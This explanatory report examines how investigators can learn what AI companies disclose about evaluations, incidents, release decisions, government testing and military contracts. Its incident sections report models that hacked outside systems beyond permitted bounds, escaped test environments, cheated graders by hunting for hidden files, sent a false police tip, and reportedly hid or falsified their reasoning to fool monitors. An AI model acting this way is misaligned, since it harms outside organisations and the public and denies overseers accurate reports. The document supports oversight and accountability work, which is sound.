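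Each run produces a log of what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. Logs are the fullest record of an evaluation, but there are far too many for people to read, so companies search them with other models. These searches tend to miss anything they aren't designed to find. After the incident, OpenAI improved its searches to catch more of the behaviour it now knew to look for.

Scoring removes much more. To pass an ExploitGym task, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The public version also checks that the model got the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI's version did not, so a model could cheat and still pass. Many agents already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read about the stricter public rules. Continuing the attack did not affect their scores, so the evaluation's result did not reflect the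 most important event in it.

Staff then summarize the results for senior managers, who may not hear about everything their teams have seen. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' behavior in May was, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after fixing the immediate fault. An investigator who asked only for memos to senior managers could easily miss what the team saw in May.

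The last step is normally a system card, but companies write those for releases, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of the attack. It published a series of web posts instead. In the first, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the model a "pre-release model". A week later the company clarified that the model was a prototype for internal use. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

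### What an outsider needs to interpret a result

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, Anthropic reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. According to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), the company said these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would try to escape when used by an ordinary customer.

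The later system card is also hard to compare with the earlier one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The earlier card included tests of whether the model could find new software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting clues about whether the setting was real. When it built one after the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. A reader comparing the two cards could think the problem was new because the earlier card did not include this test.

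The number of attempts matters for both documents. A rate of 1.5 per cent could mean three escapes in 200 runs or 300 in 20,000, and the second is much better evidence. For tests of ability, a reader also needs the number of tries the model had at each task. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries is little use to someone who runs it once, but quite useful to a criminal who can run it a thousand times.

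Safeguards can greatly change a test result. Anthropic and OpenAI both run cybersecurity tests without the full safeguards they put on released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic later found that the cyberattack filters on Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. A score obtained without those filters shows what someone who bypassed them could do with the model, but overstates what most Fable 5 customers could do.

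The model a company tests may not be the version it sells. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and another involved an unreleased research model. Apollo Research tests models for signs that they are working against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

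A company should also decide which result would worry it before it sees the result, because otherwise it can adjust the standard to fit. A reader cannot tell from Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk, "very low" for Mythos 5 and "low" for Mythos 5.1, how close either model came to a limit. Anthropic gave the nonprofit evaluator METR a private version of an August report, so METR saw more than the public did when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

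Failed and abandoned tests are the hardest to learn about, because a company can omit them without publishing anything false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. An investigator should ask a company for a list of every evaluation it planned and its reason for stopping any it did not finish.

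### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Anthropic gives two reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The misuse argument is strong for anything that works as instructions, such as an unfixed software flaw, the prompts that drew dangerous answers out of a model, or a step-by-step solution to a biology task. It doesn't cover the number of runs, the model version, the safeguards or the threshold. Success rates are a harder case because they could help a criminal choose a model, but such comparisons are already public. OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face attack included a chart from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, comparing how well various models carry out long cyberattacks.

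Even instructions can become safer to publish once the software's owner has fixed the flaw, and secrecy can hinder defenders. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack without knowing which model was behind it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI for details. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI a seven-point update (Fortune, 2026).

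Anthropic released the transcript of its most worrying incident, in which Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public repository. That release makes it hard to argue that all logs are too dangerous to publish. In July the company held back other transcripts to protect the organizations that its models had attacked. Protecting them is a good reason to remove names and stolen data, but it doesn't justify withholding dates or a description of what the model did.

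Companies also worry that publishing a test will teach models how to pass it, since questions posted online can end up in training data. In ExploitGym, once some agents had internet access, they read the test's public paper and grading code and based their plans on what they found. A company can reasonably keep its questions, solutions and grading code private, but it can still publish the scores and test conditions, and show the questions to an outside assessor to judge their quality.

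Companies that fear lawsuits have reason to withhold the records an investigation most needs, which show who knew about a danger, when they knew, and why nobody acted sooner. By August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face incident. A company's wish to avoid liability is no reason for a legislator to excuse it from disclosure. A better argument for confidentiality is that staff will write less down if they expect their words to be read in court. Anthropic describes its approach to the incidents as a "blameless postmortem", which tries to find the causes of a failure without punishing individuals. A committee can protect candour of this kind by taking internal memos in confidence, but it has much less reason to keep dates and test conditions confidential.

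### Who disclosed the incidents of July to October 2026?

An incident is an event in which a model acted outside its permitted bounds or caused or risked harm. Outside parties had reported some incidents by August, although The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that month described every incident up to then as "self-disclosed by the company involved". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that a government tester had reported one of them, and Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and other reporting show that the disclosures that autumn came from a wider mix of sources.

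| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | What they disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public, and also reported it to law enforcement | An AI agent had broken into its systems; it did not know which model | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | OpenAI's models had done it | OpenAI |
| 27 July | Anthropic told its testing partner, Irregular, and began contacting three affected organizations | Claude models had broken into the organizations' systems | Anthropic |
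| 30 July | Anthropic told the public | Three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs | Anthropic |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reported its own test | Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta made a statement | One of its models had breached another company's systems | The Next Web |
| 26 August | OpenAI told the public; METR and Redwood Research published a separate report | Full findings on the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI |
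| 9 September | Anthropic told the public | A fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed | Anthropic |
| Late September | OpenAI, outside researchers and the press told the public | Agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack US government sites | Mills |
| 26 September | Unnamed sources, through Axios | OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes | Mills |
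| 8 October | Anthropic told the US State Department | A model under test had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Curi and colleagues |
| 9 October | Anthropic told a White House task force and the public | Unauthorized use of government and other systems | Curi and colleagues |

In the first case, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack, and OpenAI disclosed that it was responsible. OpenAI correctly said in its first post that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the team's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI linked the activity to the attack on 20 July.

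Anthropic's July report can fairly be called "self-disclosed", since the two organizations the company managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and published them six days later. But it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and the earliest of the three dated from April. It found a fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and a company has a reason to read its logs more carefully when it expects an outsider to read them too.

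Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and the company found no other cases as severe. Its July and September posts left gaps. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July.

The UK incident is the clearest exception to The Next Web's description. The institute found it in its own testing, and Anthropic wrote about it afterwards. Meta's case is harder to classify because The Next Web reports the company's statement but not whether Meta volunteered it or told the breached company first. The vendor Irregular ran the tests for both Meta and Anthropic, so it held some of the relevant records. An investigator should also ask vendors for their logs.

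The Axios report relied on anonymous sources, not disclosures by the companies. Its figure needs careful interpretation because the episodes included failed attempts to get around restrictions, and some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The sources disagreed about how worrying the episodes were, and some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face attack as a one-off. The report is good evidence that the companies had far more to examine than they had published, but weak evidence of how many serious incidents there were.

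Anthropic found the October incidents itself, but its report did not identify the other government agencies involved. So details of the visa applications became public through a State Department official, who said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police said that the tip, dated 18 July, went to spam and that the delay in detecting and reporting it was "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent the tip, 11 days before the company published its report, and less than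 three weeks after Anthropic had described its search of 481 million transcripts. Either that search did not cover the test or the tip fell below the search's severity threshold.

The task force responded on 9 October that reporting incidents was "not optional", though it named no penalty.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor can read records that a company won't publish and tell the public what they show. Anthropic's arrangement with METR began with an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate the July incidents. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's.

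Anthropic compares METR's evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, although bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and METR has access only by agreement. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

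METR's first results came three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. It may be right, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

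METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A committee could use that table to start a list of documents to demand.

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

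The scopes differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team is studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

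In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of OpenAI's choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks the program plausibly meets a separate commitment OpenAI made under a White House accord.

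By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Without that right, outsiders could mistake an assessor who saw too little to find a problem for one who searched thoroughly and found nothing. Anyone relying on an assessor's report should therefore also get the access agreement and any later changes to it, and ask which records the assessor requested but did not receive.

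### What the company may not know

Even full access to a company's files may give a wrong picture of its model, because the company may have misunderstood the model itself. In its review after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used monitors that it had improved with hindsight. It found that elaborate cheating, including searching for hidden files and for grading code, had become more common during a training run that helped produce its research model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar techniques in its cybersecurity tests.

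Anthropic had a similar problem when its audits before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did in the July incidents. A company can therefore publish a reassuring rating in good faith and be wrong. Monitors designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness by reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the attack as a simulation.

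Companies sometimes learn about problems from outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an outside tip in April 2026 that led Anthropic to discover contractors using its models without permission. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. The article also covers a risk report in which Anthropic corrected an earlier one.

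Anthropic also changed its explanation of the July incidents. At first it attributed them mainly to a badly configured test, and wrote that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. By September it had reread the logs, rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic admitted it should not have made such strong claims in July based only on the model's stated beliefs.

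If an investigator had asked Anthropic for its conclusions in August, the company would have given an explanation that it soon abandoned. Someone outside the company could have checked that explanation using the transcripts, the exact model versions and the settings of each test. A request should therefore cover those records as well as the company's analysis, and require the company to report any later change in its conclusions.

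## Finding out how release decisions were made

After testing a model, a company decides whether and how to release it. Outsiders rarely see how the company decided, and if it doesn't release the model, they may never learn that the model exists.

### Who decides, and what they write down

Most frontier AI companies publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can reject the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Companies revise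 these documents often, so an investigator needs the version that was in force when the company made its decision.

The frameworks also set thresholds. OpenAI's main ones are High, which requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development too. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) places that model below Critical for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". A reader would need to know those conditions to judge how far the model fell short of the threshold.

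OpenAI gives two reasons for limiting the first release of GPT-5.6. It was unsure what its benchmarks might have missed, and the US government had asked it to start small. Only internal records could show whether OpenAI had planned a limited release before officials asked for one. To reconstruct a decision like this, an investigator should ask for:

- the reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, with earlier drafts and reviewers' comments
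- the advisory group's recommendation and any written dissent
- the threshold that applied, and any change or exception the company made to it during development
- the final decision, with its date, any conditions, and the names of the people who made it
- the papers and minutes of any board meeting that discussed the model
- messages, call notes and calendar entries from contacts with government officials
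- the launch plan, including any dates the company had promised to customers
- the list of customers who got early access, and how the company chose them

Drafts can show whether a warning became milder on its way to senior managers. The launch plan can show how much a delay would have cost. If nobody took minutes or wrote down an objection, a committee will have to interview the people who were present.

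There may soon be more board records. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for board reviews. From February, a committee could reasonably ask what the auditors told the boards.

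### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It sold Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, to the general public and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

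In a letter to six senior officials on 3 August, five Democratic senators described what followed (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

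Most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that even much weaker ones could produce the same code. It nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic adds that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because this is Anthropic's account of the testers' conclusions, a committee should ask CAISI for its findings.

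The government said much less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that it had not published the order. An unnamed official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and outsiders could read it only because Bloomberg published a copy. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce what analysis it had done and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. The government had offered no official explanation by then, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026). Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which gave lawmakers another reason to want the technical justification in writing.

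The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied partly on its power over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Commerce had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Such a suit can force an agency to produce the file behind its decision, although the end of the controls probably weakened this suit.

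Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eventually wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising because an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

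Accounts of the GPT-5.6 case differ on how much control the government had over the release. OpenAI says that it began with a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relies on an unnamed source, describes the partners as government-approved and attributes the request to two White House offices. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) describes case-by-case approval of customers. Officials shared control of the release if they approved each partner, but not if OpenAI only told them who the partners were. Messages between the company and the two offices should show which happened.

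Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the limit on its launch voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. That may be legally accurate, but OpenAI agreed to the limit within two weeks of seeing the government force a competitor's models offline. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider launch for 9 July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives.

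| Question | What the companies disclosed | What officials disclosed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Commerce restrict Anthropic's models? | Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards | The order cited the risk of foreign military intelligence use | The analysis behind the order, and who made the decision |
| Why did it lift the restrictions? | Anthropic added a filter, and CAISI tested it | Lutnick said the government had analyzed and approved Fable 5 | The test results, and the standard Anthropic had to meet |
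| Who could use Mythos 5 from 26 June? | US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure | "Certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff | How the government chose them |
| Who limited GPT-5.6? | OpenAI did, at the government's request | No named official in these accounts; a source told Axios that two White House offices had asked | The criteria for partners, and what would have followed a refusal |

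Officials had a good reason to keep the bypass technique secret until Anthropic had blocked it, but that reason does not apply to the names of the people who made the decision, the standard they used or the dates of their meetings. In August, the senators asked what the standards were and which officials were responsible. They also asked how the administration documents changes that it "formally or informally" asks a company to make, so that federal records laws apply.

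Informal requests are easy to miss. Some weeks before the June order, officials considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the access and the officials held off, so there was no order to find. Lutnick and Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 two days before its limited launch. The company and the government should both have records of contacts like these, and a committee can request both sets and compare them.

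### Government testing before release

CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, has had agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five companies it named.

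A few of the terms are public. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By May the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. An investigator should ask for the full text of each agreement and find out how long the testers get, whether they can publish their results, and what happens if they advise against a release. Because testing is voluntary, a company could presumably release a model over the testers' objections, and a record of such a decision would be among the most valuable documents an investigator could obtain.

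The executive order of 2 June added a second route by inviting companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies are responsible for a classified benchmark that determines which models the order covers.

The White House confirmed in August that it had written a framework for these reviews and would not publish it. The benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not, according to The Next Web. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several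 smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on 4 August to discuss the plan. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is a good case for classifying the benchmarks. They presumably contain cyberattack problems, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. Withholding an unclassified description of the process is much harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that a country cannot regulate such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". The secrecy also means that if a launch slips by a month, outsiders cannot tell whether the company found a problem or was waiting for the government. Since the framework is unclassified, the White House would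 need a reason other than classification to refuse to give it to a committee.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill under negotiation in September that would go beyond voluntary review. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had not yet published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A court challenge would at least require both sides to give their reasons to a judge, which nobody had to do in June.

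### Models that companies keep for themselves

These arrangements mostly begin with a public release. If a company never releases a model, the government has no launch to review and the public has no system card to read. Yet the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only. Staff may run such a model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and may give it access to the company's code and computers. California law requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but outsiders have few other regular sources of information about how companies use models internally.

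The gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

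An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and in the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies having much stronger models. But the article gives no test results or count of the employees who hold these views, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article is a good reason to ask for records, although it does not establish how dangerous the models are.

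A company might object that describing its internal models would alert competitors and thieves. That objection is weaker if the company has already publicized what the models can do. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results that an unreleased model helped to produce. A company that publicizes a model's achievements can also tell a committee, in confidence, about its risks.

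The committee should ask for a list of every model more capable than the company's best public one, whether or not the company plans to release it. For each, it should ask when staff first used the model, how many people and automated agents can use it now, which internal systems it can reach, and who monitors it. It should also request any risk assessment done before internal use began and the name of the person who approved that use. In many cases this approval is the real release decision, because the model starts doing consequential work that day.

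### The cryptography findings

The companies' best case for secrecy concerns weaknesses that their unreleased models helped them find in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing the models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government about the flaws and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

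*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies have not named the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods. Unlike a software flaw, a flaw in the mathematics has no quick fix, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves do not expect to finish doing so until the first half of 2027. An attacker who learned their methods before then could use them on systems whose owners could not quickly protect them.

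Partial secrecy also causes harm. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in its own notice. In a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). These statements could both be true if the danger was serious but would take time to arrive, but readers could not tell whether the agencies meant that. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

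Secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could, and the joint statement acknowledges that labs outside the United States are also doing research. This makes it urgent to replace the old methods. But even a few months' head start would help defenders, so the chance of rediscovery is not a good reason to publish the attack now.

The companies also withhold the exact dates of the discoveries. They say they reported them "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The dates would help an attacker very little, so the reason for withholding the method does not apply to them.

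Several groups outside the companies need to know more than the public does. The agencies responsible for defence need the attack method. NIST's cryptographers need enough detail to confirm that the replacement standards are unaffected, and a few independent cryptographers should check their conclusion under the same restrictions. The operators of banking, communications and power systems need to know which algorithms to replace first, but not how the attack works. Allied governments' security agencies need at least as much information as those operators, because their citizens rely on the same cryptography.

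In Congress, the intelligence committees are the obvious recipients of this information because their members and cleared staff already handle classified material. They need to know the dates of discovery and notification, who had access to the findings, and what officials advised disclosing. They should also ask whether the models that found the flaws are still in use, for what work, and what prevents an employee or an intruder from using them to find the same flaws again.

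## Finding out what governments have bought

A US government purchase usually leaves more public records than a decision to release a model, because agencies announce large awards and record most spending in searchable public databases. These records show who signed an agreement, when, and how much money the government committed, but rarely what the government may do with the model.

### Tracing the Pentagon's 2025 awards

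On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling". CDAO (2025) described the work only broadly, as developing AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", and gave no contract numbers.

A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement. An obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far, and a payment is money it has actually sent. Companies prefer to advertise the ceiling, which is the largest figure. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), written by a Google executive, uses the word "ceiling" in the text but not in the headline.

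The Pentagon also publishes a daily list of its larger contracts. The Department of War's (then the Department of Defense's) *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) shows that CDAO obligated $1,999,998, or 1 per cent of the ceiling, to each of Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. OpenAI's award, for the same amounts, was listed in June. xAI announced an award on 14 July, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the name it signed under. A search for "xAI" in a spending database will probably miss the award.

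An investigator can follow OpenAI's award through these steps.

| Step | Where to look | What it shows for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Agency and company websites | A $200 million ceiling and a broad purpose |
| Award notice | The Pentagon's daily contract list | Agreement number HQ0883-25-9-0012 and $1,999,998 obligated |
| Spending database | SAM.gov, the government's procurement site, or private copies of its data | A potential value of $1,999,999 |
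| Solicitation | SAM.gov and CDAO's Tradewinds site | The database entry links to none |
| Task orders | Entries linked to the agreement number | The agreement's own entry lists none |
| Modifications | The history of the database entry | One more year and one more dollar |
| Terms of use | The agreement, the company's usage policy and any reseller's contract | Nothing in the database; OpenAI has published some clauses |

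The database figures come from *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal entry published by HigherGov, a private company. The $200 million ceiling appears there only in the quoted award notice, so a search for AI contracts worth more than $10 million could miss the agreement. The Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when the entry last changed, on 31 March 2026, although the agreement was nine months old and had originally been due to end that summer.

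HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015* show $1,999,998 obligated to Anthropic and AIQ Phase, but both entries date from August 2025 and would not include later changes. None of the three entries shows payments. Private copies can also contain errors. For example, the Anthropic entry lists Dianne Feinstein, who died in 2023, as a current senator for California. An investigator should confirm important figures on SAM.gov, where Pentagon entries appear after a 90-day delay. USAspending.gov, the best-known federal spending site, is less useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, pointed out in 2023 that agencies did not have to report this kind of agreement there.

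A large contract ceiling can also distract from bigger commitments elsewhere. Poulson found a little-noticed agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command. It has no headline figure of $200 million, but HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows $3.5 million obligated under it for "AI platform training".

The solicitation would show what the Pentagon asked companies to offer. OpenAI's entry lists the award as competed but the number of bidders as "not applicable". Task orders, which assign specific jobs under a broader agreement, would show what the Pentagon wanted the models to do. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for these orders.

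Modifications to a contract can matter more than the original agreement. The Intercept's documents include an OpenAI contract amended on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work. If the amendment is that agreement, as seems likely, it made a major change to what the military could do with OpenAI's models, but the database shows only a later end date and an extra dollar.

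### Where the trail stops

All four awards are other transaction agreements, which Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses them to buy prototypes quickly from companies that rarely work for it. They produce fewer records than ordinary contracts. The companies do not have to follow federal cost accounting standards or file a subcontracting plan. A losing bidder for an ordinary contract can protest to GAO, whose published decisions often explain how the agency chose the winner, but GAO considers little about an other transaction agreement beyond whether the agency was entitled to use one.

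A committee should ask the Pentagon for its written approvals of the four awards, which should still exist. When the Pentagon made these awards, a senior official had to approve in writing any prototype agreement expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, and explain why this type of agreement was essential. The Pentagon had to notify Congress in advance only if the expected cost was above $500 million. If the Pentagon has no approvals because it expected to spend far less than $100 million, the announced ceilings were a poor guide to planned spending. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition. That contract will have a different number, so an investigator should search for the company again.

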